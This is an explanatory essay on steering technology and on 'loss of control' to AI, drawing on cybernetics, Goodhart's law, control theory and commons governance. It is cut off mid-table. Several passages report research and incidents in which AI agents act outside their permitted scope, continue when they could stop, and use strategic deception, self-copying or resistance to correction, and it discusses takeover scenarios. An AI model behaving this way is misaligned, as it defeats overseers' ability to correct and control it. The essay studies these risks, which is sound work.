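# Can technology be steered toward shared human goals when no single system is in charge?

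## What does it mean to steer technology when nothing is in charge of it?

To steer a technology is to change its course on purpose, and to correct it when the results go wrong. A car has a driver to do this, but many of the arrangements that modern life depends on have no one in charge. The supply of coffee is an example. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people in rich regions can reliably buy coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of them acting out of self-interest, keep up a long chain of production and transport. No one plans the whole chain. Growers respond to the prices buyers offer, and shop owners respond to the queues at their counters.

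Such an arrangement is a societal system, meaning a large body of people, rules and machines that produces outcomes nobody fully plans. Economies, states and cultures are all examples. People can still steer these systems. They boycott a brand, go on strike, pay more for beans grown in a way they approve of, or press a government to regulate the trade. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that ordinary buying and working shape an economy much more than these deliberate acts do. A societal system can therefore serve people tolerably for a long time with little steering, though it can also serve them badly. Markets have no built-in ethical prohibitions, and the same mechanism that brings coffee to a shop sustains a worldwide trade in trafficked people.

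One standard for judging whether such a system has gone wrong is whether it serves shared human goals, the basic needs that nearly everyone has: food, shelter, health, safety and a say in collective decisions. This standard is more modest than "what people want" and works better, since people want incompatible things. A hedonist, who thinks happiness is the only final good, and a follower of Kant, who thinks the highest good is to act from duty, disagree about what life is for, but both need food. Failure to meet these needs is also easier to recognize than failure to live well, because hungry people can be counted. The standard does not settle what to do when cheap energy for one town means dirty air for the next. A say in collective decisions is also more contested than the other goals, but it belongs on the list partly because people without it have little means of defending their food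 and shelter.

### Alignment, of a model and of a society

In AI research, "alignment" usually describes a single model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition under which an AI system is aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that the party intends to pursue. Alignment in this sense is always relative to a particular party. When Air Canada's chatbot gave discounts that company policy did not allow, it was misaligned with the airline, but a customer may have had no complaint.

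Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to societal systems. They define it as the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or an economy, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that present systems satisfy everyone or are just. By this definition, an economy that keeps bread cheap but pays its bakers badly is partly aligned.

Aligning each model is not enough to align the society that uses the models. A model may do exactly what a firm asks and have no fault for its engineers to repair, while many firms asking for similar things together leave most people worse off.

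The gap between the two matters more now that companies sell AI agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited supervision, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for a person to decide what to do with the answer. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports on a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international assessment of AI risks. He said that agents can work on a problem "for hours, days", with their own credentials and internet access, and that more autonomy means less oversight. An agent can place the order that a clerk used to place, so agents take up positions in societal systems that people used to fill.

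### A takeover by one system, or a drift caused by many

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a single system that seizes control. The reasoning starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has resources, stays switched on and prevents interference. A capable agent with a goal its makers did not intend might therefore resist correction. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on this case because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

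The other danger has no such villain, as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co. Its owner knows the workers and their families and wants to keep them on. Then a technology company brings out robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. A competitor buys them, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner has to follow or close. Every robot in the story makes hammers as instructed, and the owner acts reasonably at each step. But if the same thing happens in every trade, the economy ends up with little need for people, even though nobody chose that result. Kulveit and colleagues call the general process gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over societal systems as AI replaces them in many small steps.

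A developer can guard against a takeover by testing a model for hidden aims, restricting what it can reach and shutting it down. But shutting down the robots at Hammer Co. changes almost nothing, because the competitor still has its own. One way to end such rivalry would be a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single top-level decision-making agency for the whole world, but one with the wrong aims would bring back the danger of a takeover.

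Both dangers could be present at once, and an institution that already relies on machines it does not understand would presumably be easier for a hostile machine to capture. The story of drift also depends on the forecast that machines will outperform people, at lower cost, in nearly all kinds of work, though it does not require any machine to scheme.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

Current work uses "loss of control" to mean either losing control of an AI system or losing control of what people care about.

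Most official definitions of loss of control concern the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a lower threshold: humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares many such definitions and finds that some refer to control and others to oversight. An operator could keep one without the other, for example by watching an agent closely but having no way to stop it.

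Experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of an AI system, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 recent studies of eight properties that would make a system hard to control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They judged the risk "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence, not a probability. Most of the findings pointed toward danger, but they came from artificial settings, and no study scored high on whether its results would hold in real deployment. The models studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

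Incident reports fill some of that gap. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) examined 22 of them, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and 102 safety evaluations. In thirteen incidents the agent continued when it could have stopped, and in twenty its surroundings allowed an action outside its permitted scope to take effect. So even in this narrower sense, loss of control often depended on what people had not blocked as well as on the agent. An agent that exceeds its limits is still very different from one that nobody can bring back under control.

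Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. This definition rules out control over traveling faster than light, which physics forbids, and over winning a fair lottery, which depends on luck and so cannot be done reliably. It also rules out control over the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does. The definition shifts attention from the machine to the person who wants something. In the paper's example, a farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will go hungry. Chin and colleagues go on to give four conditions that anyone in control must meet.

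By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues cite courts swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI. If forgeries arrive faster than officials can check them, a court can no longer reliably decide cases on genuine evidence, even though no AI system has acquired authority over the court or tried to. A region's bread supply could fail in a similar way. If its mills, shippers and supermarkets all placed orders through AI systems that shared one fault, shops might run out of bread even though none of the systems held power over the food supply as a government or a monopolist does. In both cases, people lose control because the disruption exceeds what they can cope with.

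Conversely, people may keep what they care about without directing the machines involved, much as they get coffee without directing the barista. If an agent escapes its restrictions but someone isolates it before it does damage, people have lost control of an AI system and very little else. Writers often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of what people care about. I think Chin and colleagues are right to ask for the steps in between.

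Some existing definitions partly cover the wider meaning. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control but leave it out of their review. In this kind of loss, competitive pressure or trust leads people to delegate important decisions to AI systems until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passive ceding of control and active undermining of it, by a single system or by many. Both definitions still depend on whether people control the AI systems, so a town that supervised its AI well but had no bread would not count as having lost control.

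A drawback of Chin and colleagues' definition is its breadth. They accept that a person who misses a train has lost control of something, and that such losses happen all the time. To separate minor losses from serious ones, they ask who has lost control and at what level. They give the example of the Titanic, which would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but sank because five flooded. For steering technology, the serious losses are the lasting ones, in which people can no longer set or achieve goals that matter to them, whether or not an AI system has gained control.

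A deeper objection is that nobody ever had control of a society, so nobody can lose it. Some social theorists hold that an outsider can disturb a social system but never command it, and they recommend observing how the system works and shaping its conditions instead. Chin and colleagues reply that doing this until the system reliably gives the desired result is what they mean by control. That answers the objection for a government or a company, but it works less well for humanity as a whole, which they concede has no defined seat of authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed means of correcting itself. Saying that "humanity" steers a technology is shorthand, and one has to ask which people noticed the problem and which of them were able to act.

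### From Butler to the present

The worry about machines that nobody directs is older than computers. Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as a young man in New Zealand, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about evolving machines. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. "Day by day", he wrote, "the machines are gaining ground upon us", as more people spend their lives tending them, though no machine in the letter plots to bring this about.

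Butler's letter is partly a joke, but two of its points have lasted. He expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they depended on people for repair and reproduction, which makes human usefulness the safeguard. He also expected machines to keep people as owners keep horses and dogs, well fed and probably better off than before. Such a future would meet most basic needs but deny people a say, so it would pass a standard that covered only food and shelter. His conclusion is weaker. He called for the destruction of every machine and claimed that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. But people may keep machines because they find them useful, even if they could give them up.

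Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, supplied a mechanism that Butler lacked. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he granted that people might in principle understand anything a machine does. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it works, so their criticism may come too late to prevent anything. Human action, he wrote, "is a feedback action": a person acts, perceives the result and adjusts. Without timely information, a person who can switch a machine off may not know when to do it. Wiener compared someone in this position to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his body.

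Wiener's example of a bottle factory is closer to present concerns than his better-known remarks about learning machines. The owner programs the factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens without the factory seizing control of anything. Wiener also saw that a process can be too slow, rather than too fast, for people to judge it fully. Science develops so slowly compared with a human life that an individual scientist sees only a small part of it and can judge only in part whether it serves the ends he cares about.

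In later decades the single powerful machine became the usual subject. Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) treats control mainly as the problem of making a machine's objectives match human values. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay from the same year by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for a different concern, that AI labor may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. In 2025 they focused entirely on the slow loss of human influence, though they described the wider discussion as still largely about deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover. By 2026 the Singapore Consensus listed systemic loss of control among the topics of emerging research. Researchers have partly shifted their attention to the drift of whole societies, but there has been no review of the evidence for it comparable to the one Uuk and colleagues carried out for power-seeking systems.

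Whether people can keep technology serving shared human goals therefore depends on three conditions. First, someone has to discover that results have gone wrong while there is still time to correct them, and the discovery has to change what happens next. Second, competition must not override this feedback, as it does for the owner of Hammer Co., who knows what the robots will do to the town but buys them anyway. Third, people have to keep the power to use what they learn. A strike, boycott or vote can correct a societal system only while those who run it need the work, money or consent that people can withhold.

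## What does a system need in order to be kept on course?

A thermostat is the usual example of feedback, the use of a system's results to change what it does next. In an office that should stay within two degrees of 20°C, a sensor reads the temperature, a switch compares the reading with the setting, and a heater or cooler acts on the difference. The cycle then repeats. The loop works without information about why the room is cold, so it responds in the same way whether the cause is an open window or a frosty night. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it will keep heating through a warm spell.

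The thermostat's response opposes the change that triggered it, which engineers call negative feedback. In positive feedback, the response reinforces the change. For example, when a microphone is in front of its own loudspeaker, it picks up sound that the system has already amplified and feeds it back to be amplified again, which soon produces a howl.

Even a good thermostat responds only after the room has begun to cool. A passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) explains that a regulator that works from errors can never be fully efficient, because it detects disturbances only through the variable it is meant to hold constant. The steadier a thermostat keeps the temperature, the less information it gets about those disturbances. An outdoor thermometer could start the heater before the room cools, but then someone has to know how the weather affects the room.

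### Four conditions of control

Chin and colleagues turn this engineering idea into four conditions of control, one of which is the loop. These conditions also apply to companies and governments.

Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament, for example, sets no goals. Clinging to an old goal can be as damaging as having none. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but one who insists on the original route may lose the holiday. Goals can also drift. A research community that wanted to publish good work may come to want as many publications as possible.

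A system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can fail at any of the three steps. Sensing fails when a bus company counts only the passengers who use its app, because it will count few elderly people and may cut the routes they depend on. Deciding fails when a driver sees ice on the road but doesn't slow down. An intervention can fail because it is in the wrong place, as when France built the sophisticated fortifications of the Maginot Line and the German army went around them through Belgium.

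The system also needs requisite variety, meaning at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that doesn't help if the landlord has capped its output to save fuel. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours. Too many disturbances at once can also keep a system from responding as it otherwise could. An office that can answer any one request for information may miss its legal deadlines when a thousand arrive together.

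Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goal of the whole and with one another, though they need not be the same. A delivery driver who doesn't care about his employer's growth is aligned with the company if he delivers the parcels on time. Two managers can both be loyal to a company and still undo each other's work if one lays off staff to cut costs while the other hires to raise output.

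Chin and colleagues point out that the last two conditions are in tension. A company that dictates every turn of a driver's route makes him predictable, but he can no longer get around a closed road. To keep control of its deliveries, the company may have to let him choose the route. They connect this with what the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which more control at one level tends to mean less at another.

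### How many responses are enough?

The condition about variety comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, who gave it a mathematical form. *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses and V(E) the variety of the outcomes that remain. K is the variety that buffering absorbs without any response, as thick walls absorb small changes in the weather. Variety here is measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, two bits a choice among four, and three bits a choice among eight.

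Suppose a disturbance moves a dial to any of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with equal probability. The regulator's task is to return the dial to 0, but it can only leave the dial alone or turn it back by one. If it turns 1 back to 0, 3 to 2, 5 to 4 and 7 to 6, the dial still ends up in one of four positions. Three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits of outcome. A regulator that could turn the dial back by any number from 0 to 7 would have three bits of response and could always return it to 0.

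No way of choosing between the two responses can limit the outcomes of eight disturbances to fewer than four positions. Under either response, different disturbances lead to different positions, so at most two disturbances, one for each response, can lead to the same position.

When some disturbances are more likely than others, Shannon's entropy replaces counting. In the version that *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) discusses, the subtraction holds for a regulator that always responds to the same disturbance in the same way. A regulator that responds erratically controls less with the same set of responses.

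In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. In his words, quoted in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022), a system's "capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety". So a regulator with many powers also needs enough information to choose among them. If an agency has eight penalties but learns only whether a factory passed or failed its inspection, it has one bit of information to act on and can match at most two of the penalties to what it knows.

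Applying the law outside engineering is harder because someone has to decide what counts as a separate disturbance. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this choice the key assumption behind any real-world use of the law. A thousand forged documents count as one disturbance if a court can reject them all with a single test, but as a thousand if it must examine each by hand. The law also doesn't account for scale. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which applies these ideas to the military, argues that a controller needs responses of the right size as well as enough different ones. A hundred village fire crews may know more ways to fight a fire than one national service, but still be unable to stop a forest fire unless they act together.

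### What a regulator has to know

Chin and colleagues require a decision-maker to have a good model of what it is trying to change. They rely on a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The paper's theorem is narrower than its title, which taken literally would mean that nobody could steer a technology without understanding it. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators, where "optimal" means making the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy in which several states of the system may correspond to one state of the regulator. For example, a thermostat that treats all cold rooms alike is a very crude copy of this kind.

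An optimal regulator gains nothing by responding differently to the same state of the system. Removing that variation leaves one fixed response for each state, and "model" here means only this correspondence. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system perfectly, which no government does.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, observe that the original proof never showed that every good regulator is a model, because it does not cover regulators that are more complex than they need to be. Their replacement does not require perfect knowledge. It starts from a "good set" of acceptable states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. An agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can interpret any such agent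 as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives.

This generality means that the model may be trivial. A heater stuck on low in a place where the weather hardly changes would count as having a model, made up of a single unchanging belief that the weather is mild. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, since someone else could interpret the same heater differently. So the mathematics only weakly supports the claim that regulators must understand what they regulate. A town doesn't need to know the chemistry to close a factory that is poisoning its river, but it will need to know more if it wants to keep the factory open and the river clean.

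### The effect of delay

A regulator with good information and enough responses can still fail because it acts too late. Let x be the amount by which some harm exceeds the level people will accept, and suppose that it grows at rate r when nobody interferes. A regulator corrects it in proportion to its size a time T ago, because that is the latest figure it has:

dx/dt = r x(t) − k x(t − T)

The number k is the strength of the correction. Without delay, any k greater than r makes the harm shrink. With delay, a k that is too large also fails, because the regulator keeps pushing against a harm that has already gone and drives x below zero. It then responds to that old figure by letting the harm grow back, and each swing is bigger than the last.

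The upper limit on k is the strength at which the swings neither grow nor die away. If they have frequency ω, the equation requires r = k cos ωT and ω = k sin ωT. Dividing the second by the first gives

tan(ωT) / (ωT) = 1 / (rT)

For angles between zero and a right angle, the tangent is always larger than the angle, so the left side is greater than 1 and the equation can hold only if rT is less than 1. When rT is 0.1, any k between r and about 15r will work. When rT is 0.5, k must be between r and about 2.5r, and when rT is 0.9, between r and 1.17r. Once rT reaches 1, no strength of correction works.

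A quantity that grows at rate r doubles every 0.69/r, so T must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times to meet the condition. If a harm doubles every four months, the delay can be at most 5.8 months, which is less time than many laws take to pass. If it doubles every two years, the limit is 2.9 years. T runs from the moment the harm changes until the correction takes effect, so an agency that decides within a week but relies on annual statistics is still slow. An agency that cannot shorten T can try to lower r, for example by making companies release a product in stages.

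This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real harm. Few harms grow exponentially for long, and a regulator that knows the growth rate and remembers its past corrections can calculate the current harm and respond to that instead of to an old figure. A perfect forecast would remove the limit on T, but the errors in an imperfect one grow along with the harm. Suppose the latest figure is a year old, nobody has intervened since, and the regulator believes the harm doubles every four months. It will multiply the old figure by 8. If the harm actually doubles every three months, the right factor is 16, and the regulator is preparing for half the actual harm.

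AI capability also differs from harm, because a model that can complete longer tasks might do more damage or help people prevent it, depending on who uses it and what defenses are in place. If capability doubles every four months, that doesn't mean lawmakers have less than six months to act.

### When the measure stops tracking the goal

A lamp held next to a thermostat's sensor can make it read 20°C while the rest of the room freezes. The loop will then keep the reading on target and leave the room cold. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people have a reason to distort a measure in this way. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) repeats the usual wording: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

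The American bank Wells Fargo tracked how many additional accounts its customers opened. That number could be a fair sign of satisfied customers as long as nobody's pay depended on it. According to Chin and colleagues, the bank was accused of rewarding staff so heavily for new accounts that they set up fake ones. Chin and colleagues also imagine a delivery company that pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, and a driver who scans each parcel at the door and then keeps it.

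Chin and colleagues classify these cases as misaligned goals, which describes the employees well enough, but for the manager they are also failures of sensing. An ordinary faulty sensor's errors may average out or can be corrected once and for all, but under Goodhart's law the error grows with the pressure on the measure and always makes performance look better than it is. If a manager responds to bad figures by raising the bonus, the next figures will be better but less accurate. Surprise visits and customer complaints help because they give the manager information that the staff do not control, though these too become targets if someone's pay depends on them.

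### Accidents as failures of control

Two researchers who study industrial accidents explain why an organization may lose control even when no one in it intends harm and no machine is unusually dangerous.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described work as movement inside three boundaries in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). The company goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, the staff are overloaded if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move work toward the third boundary. People notice a slow procedure every day, but they may not discover where the safety boundary lies until they have crossed it. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge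 in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the schedule and the crew had made separate choices, and nobody saw how they combined.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same idea to build a method for analyzing accidents, which she described in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a set of constraints that a hierarchy of controllers must enforce. Legislatures constrain agencies, agencies constrain companies, and managers constrain the people who run the plant, while reports on what is happening travel back up. An accident occurs when this structure fails to enforce a constraint, which can happen even if every part works as designed. A controller can fail to give a necessary instruction, give an unsafe one, give the right one at the wrong time, or apply it for too short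 or too long a time. Leveson often traces such errors to a controller whose understanding of the process no longer matches its actual state.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 fits both accounts. Engineers had correctly identified the danger that a rubber seal would fail in the cold, but managers under schedule pressure launched on a cold morning anyway. An official report quoted by Chin and colleagues found that the drive to reach 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches. Chin and colleagues point out that one can blame either a seal with too little tolerance for cold or a goal of launching quickly that conflicted with launching safely. The second explanation matters more for prevention, because a better seal would have left the schedule pressure in place to reduce some other safety margin. Better sensing alone would not have been enough either, since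 the existing warning did not change the decision.

### Perrier's case for control theory in AI

Engineers who design aircraft or chemical plants can often calculate in advance how far a disturbance will push the system and whether it will settle. Perrier argues that AI alignment researchers should aim for guarantees of this kind. He thinks much of their research reports what one model did in one test, which makes results hard to generalize. He also says there is no agreed account of where each safeguard acts and how it affects the others. To provide one, he proposes an Alignment Control Stack with ten layers, from computer chips to society.

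| Layer | Examples of what people can measure | Examples of how they can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Temperature, power use, hardware errors | Voltage regulation, error-correcting memory |
| 2. System software | Processor and memory use, access logs | Limits on resources, isolation of programs |
| 3. AI framework | Size and stability of training updates | Caps on the size of updates |
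| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters, computing cost | Choice of network design |
| 5. Training process | Errors during training | Data filtering, choice of objective |
| 6. Behavioral output | Accuracy, toxicity | Output filters, referral to a person |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Internal features linked to a behavior | Edits to the parts responsible |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings, failures in adversarial tests | Training on human feedback, written principles |
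| 9. Multi-agent and social | Cooperation and conflict among agents | Incentives, communication rules |
| 10. Societal impact | Job losses, inequality, public trust | Laws, audits, public debate |

Lower and higher layers affect each other. Poor training data at layer 5 can defeat a good output filter at layer 6, and a harm found at layer 10 may require a change in the data. For systems that meet at the same level, such as two companies' AI agents, Perrier proposes using game theory. Analysts can use it to check whether agents that each act sensibly on their own would end up in a bad equilibrium, and whether a different rule or reward would change the result.

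To show how two layers might fit together, he gives a toy model:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

The first line describes how the model's parameters w change when the training process applies an update u. The second computes a score y for the model's behavior, such as a toxicity rating, as a fixed weighted sum of the parameters. The aim is to keep y near a target without making large updates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings, estimates the parameters from the score, and a controller uses the estimate to choose the update. By a classic theorem, an engineer can design the filter and the controller separately and still get the best expected tradeoff between staying near the target and keeping updates small.

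The theorem assumes linear equations, a quadratic cost and normally distributed noise, and real language models do not behave so simply. Even in the toy model, one score reveals only one combination of the parameters. The score stays the same when the parameters drift in any direction that leaves this combination unchanged. Noise would generally build up in those directions, and no controller could correct it because the measurements would not show it. Control engineers call this a lack of observability. The remedy is to measure more things, which is a reason to take interpretability research seriously, as Perrier does by giving it its own layer.

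Some critics consider modern AI too large and irregular for control theory. Perrier replies that the theory's stochastic and robust branches exist to handle uncertainty, and that even an approximate model can yield useful safety bounds. Other critics prefer to learn from gradual deployment. He replies that adaptive control does this too, but with principles for deciding when to adapt. Both replies are fair, though a bound is only as reliable as the assumption about how wrong the model might be. His answer on Goodhart's law is weaker. He says that the problem affects every method that optimizes something, and that robust methods can plan for attempts to game the objective. But they can plan only for the kinds of gaming someone has thought of, and a system optimized to score well may find others.

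The stack is most convincing in its lower layers, where engineers already use these methods to regulate voltages and schedule jobs. Perrier offers no equations for the controls at layer 10, which he describes as mainly human, such as legislation and public debate. He acknowledges that these controls adapt slowly and are hard to coordinate between countries.

### From machines to societies

A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature, and the room has no preferences about it. A society has no single owner to choose its goals, and its members care which goals are chosen, so each of these results has to be shown to hold for societies too.

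Ashby's law can still be satisfied without a single controller, because the responses it counts can belong to many people. Households, firms, courts and ministries all absorb disturbances, and a town with several independent suppliers of bread has responses that no central office needs to know about. But many of these actors may respond in the same way, or in ways that cancel out, so the real variety can be smaller than the number of actors suggests. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, complains that applying the law to institutions and nations is "more art than science". That is a good reason to distrust any figure in bits for a country's variety, but it doesn't suggest that two responses could deal with eight different problems.

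The precise numbers in the argument about delay also don't carry over to a society, which contains many feedback loops running at different speeds. A shop can raise a price the same day, while a legislature may need years. A quick local response might hold a harm in check until a slower one arrives, or make it worse by reacting to the same outdated information. It is still true that the faster a harm grows, the less useful old information becomes, and that a stronger response does not make up for this.

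People also react to forecasts. If a town is warned of a bread shortage, some residents will buy extra loaves, which brings the shortage forward. If it is warned of an epidemic, people may stay at home, and the forecast turns out to be wrong because they believed it. This makes forecasting less effective against delay, because the forecaster also has to predict the effects of the forecast. Chin and colleagues leave such strategic reactions largely to further work. Goodhart's law, by contrast, is more important in a society than in a machine, because it is about people who know what is being measured. Rasmussen's and Leveson's accounts need the least adjustment because they were about organizations from the start, although both assume that people can agree on what an accident is.

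People often lack that kind of agreement. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, an observer chooses the good set, and the physics of the system does not determine that choice. People can use control theory to reach a goal or to show that they cannot reach it, but not to decide whose goal to adopt. Shared needs such as food and health narrow the disagreement, but people may still differ about how much risk of hunger is acceptable and who should bear it.

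Even where control is possible, it may be undesirable. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose 2022 argument Chin and colleagues summarize, distinguishes self-control, which is usually good, from control over others, which at its extreme is slavery. He suggests that some forms of control over AI systems might not be good either. Another philosopher, Vacek, replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over them is desirable. When the system is a society, those being controlled are certainly people, so Nyholm's distinction fully applies. But it has no place in Ashby's inequality, under which a government that faces more disturbances than it can answer may add to its own responses or reduce what its citizens are able to do, with equal effect. Chin and colleagues give restrictions on free speech as an example of the second method. However, a government also relies on its citizens to learn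 what is going wrong. An official who silences complaints has fewer of them to answer, but may not learn that a district has run out of medicine until people there have died.

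## How well have societies steered technology so far?

A government that depends on its citizens for information struggles to collect it, because what they know is scattered and goes out of date quickly. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central office could ever gather it. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Statistics omit such details because they lump together goods that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that people on the spot must make the decisions, but that they also need to know how their plans fit with everyone else's.

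### Steering without a planner

Prices supply much of that knowledge. In Hayek's example, the price of tin rises because a source has disappeared or someone has found a new use for the metal. Manufacturers who use tin don't need to know which happened. They use less of it or switch to another material, whose price then rises, so its users economize too. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know the cause and nobody has given an order.

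But prices reflect only the costs that buyers and sellers have to take into account. In 1974 the price of a can of hairspray covered the metal, the propellant and the labor, but not the damage the propellant would do to the ozone layer. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. Prices also reflect what people want only if they can pay for it, so a hungry family without any money has no effect on the price of bread.

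In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) and later work, the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom described a similar adjustment in politics. Officials can't foresee every effect of a policy, so they compare a few options close to the current one, try one and revise it when someone objects. If a farm ministry overlooks what a pesticide does to fish, anglers and the fisheries agency will complain. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment. It protects people who are organized and have some leverage, and Lindblom himself stressed in 1977 that business has far more leverage than other groups because governments need firms to invest. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that small steps are enough only when existing policies work fairly well and both the problems and the means of dealing with them change slowly.

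Neither process reliably protects a shared resource such as a fishery or an aquifer. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users of an open pasture would inevitably ruin it. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found many groups that had avoided this. She began with the groundwater on the coast near Los Angeles, where cities, water companies and oil companies pumped so much that seawater seeped in. Anyone who cut back alone would have left more water for the rest. The users formed an association that met monthly, went to court to settle how much each could pump, and persuaded voters to create a district to replenish the basin. The lawsuit alone lasted from 1945 to 1961.

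Ostrom and her colleagues then compared fisheries and irrigation systems around the world. More than 70 percent of the 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than among the government-run ones. She could not find any specific rule that always worked, but eight broader "design principles" were common among arrangements that had lasted:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
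- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more pay more.
- Most of those affected can help change the rules.
- People who are users, or answer to the users, monitor both the resource and how much each person takes.
- Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognizes their right to make rules.
- When the resource belongs to a larger system, several layers of organization manage it, from local to regional.

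A 2009 review of more than 100 studies found that two-thirds supported the principles. But Ostrom's laboratory experiments suggest that cooperation is harder when people cannot communicate. Eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group would have done much better by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource than the 64 that game theory predicted selfish players would put in. Anonymous players who could not communicate put in even more than 64, but overuse fell when they were allowed to talk. Pumpers in one basin can meet every month to talk, but the world's motorists cannot.

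### Four attempts at correction

The four cases below differ in scale and outcome. Dating a warning takes some judgment. The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide would warm the earth, but he thought this would be slow and pleasant, so the table dates the climate warning to 1965, when scientific advisers warned the American president. "Effective action" means the first binding rules that led to a large fall in the harm.

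| Case | From warning to effective action | Who bore the cost | Substitutes | Could anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 to 1987: 13 years | Chemical and appliance makers, their customers, and rich countries that helped poorer ones | Partly ready in 1987, improved afterward | Yes, through production records and air samples |
| Leaded gasoline | 1925 to 1973 in the United States: 48 years; to 2021 worldwide: 96 years | Refiners, motorists and makers of the additive | Available from the start | Yes, by testing fuel |
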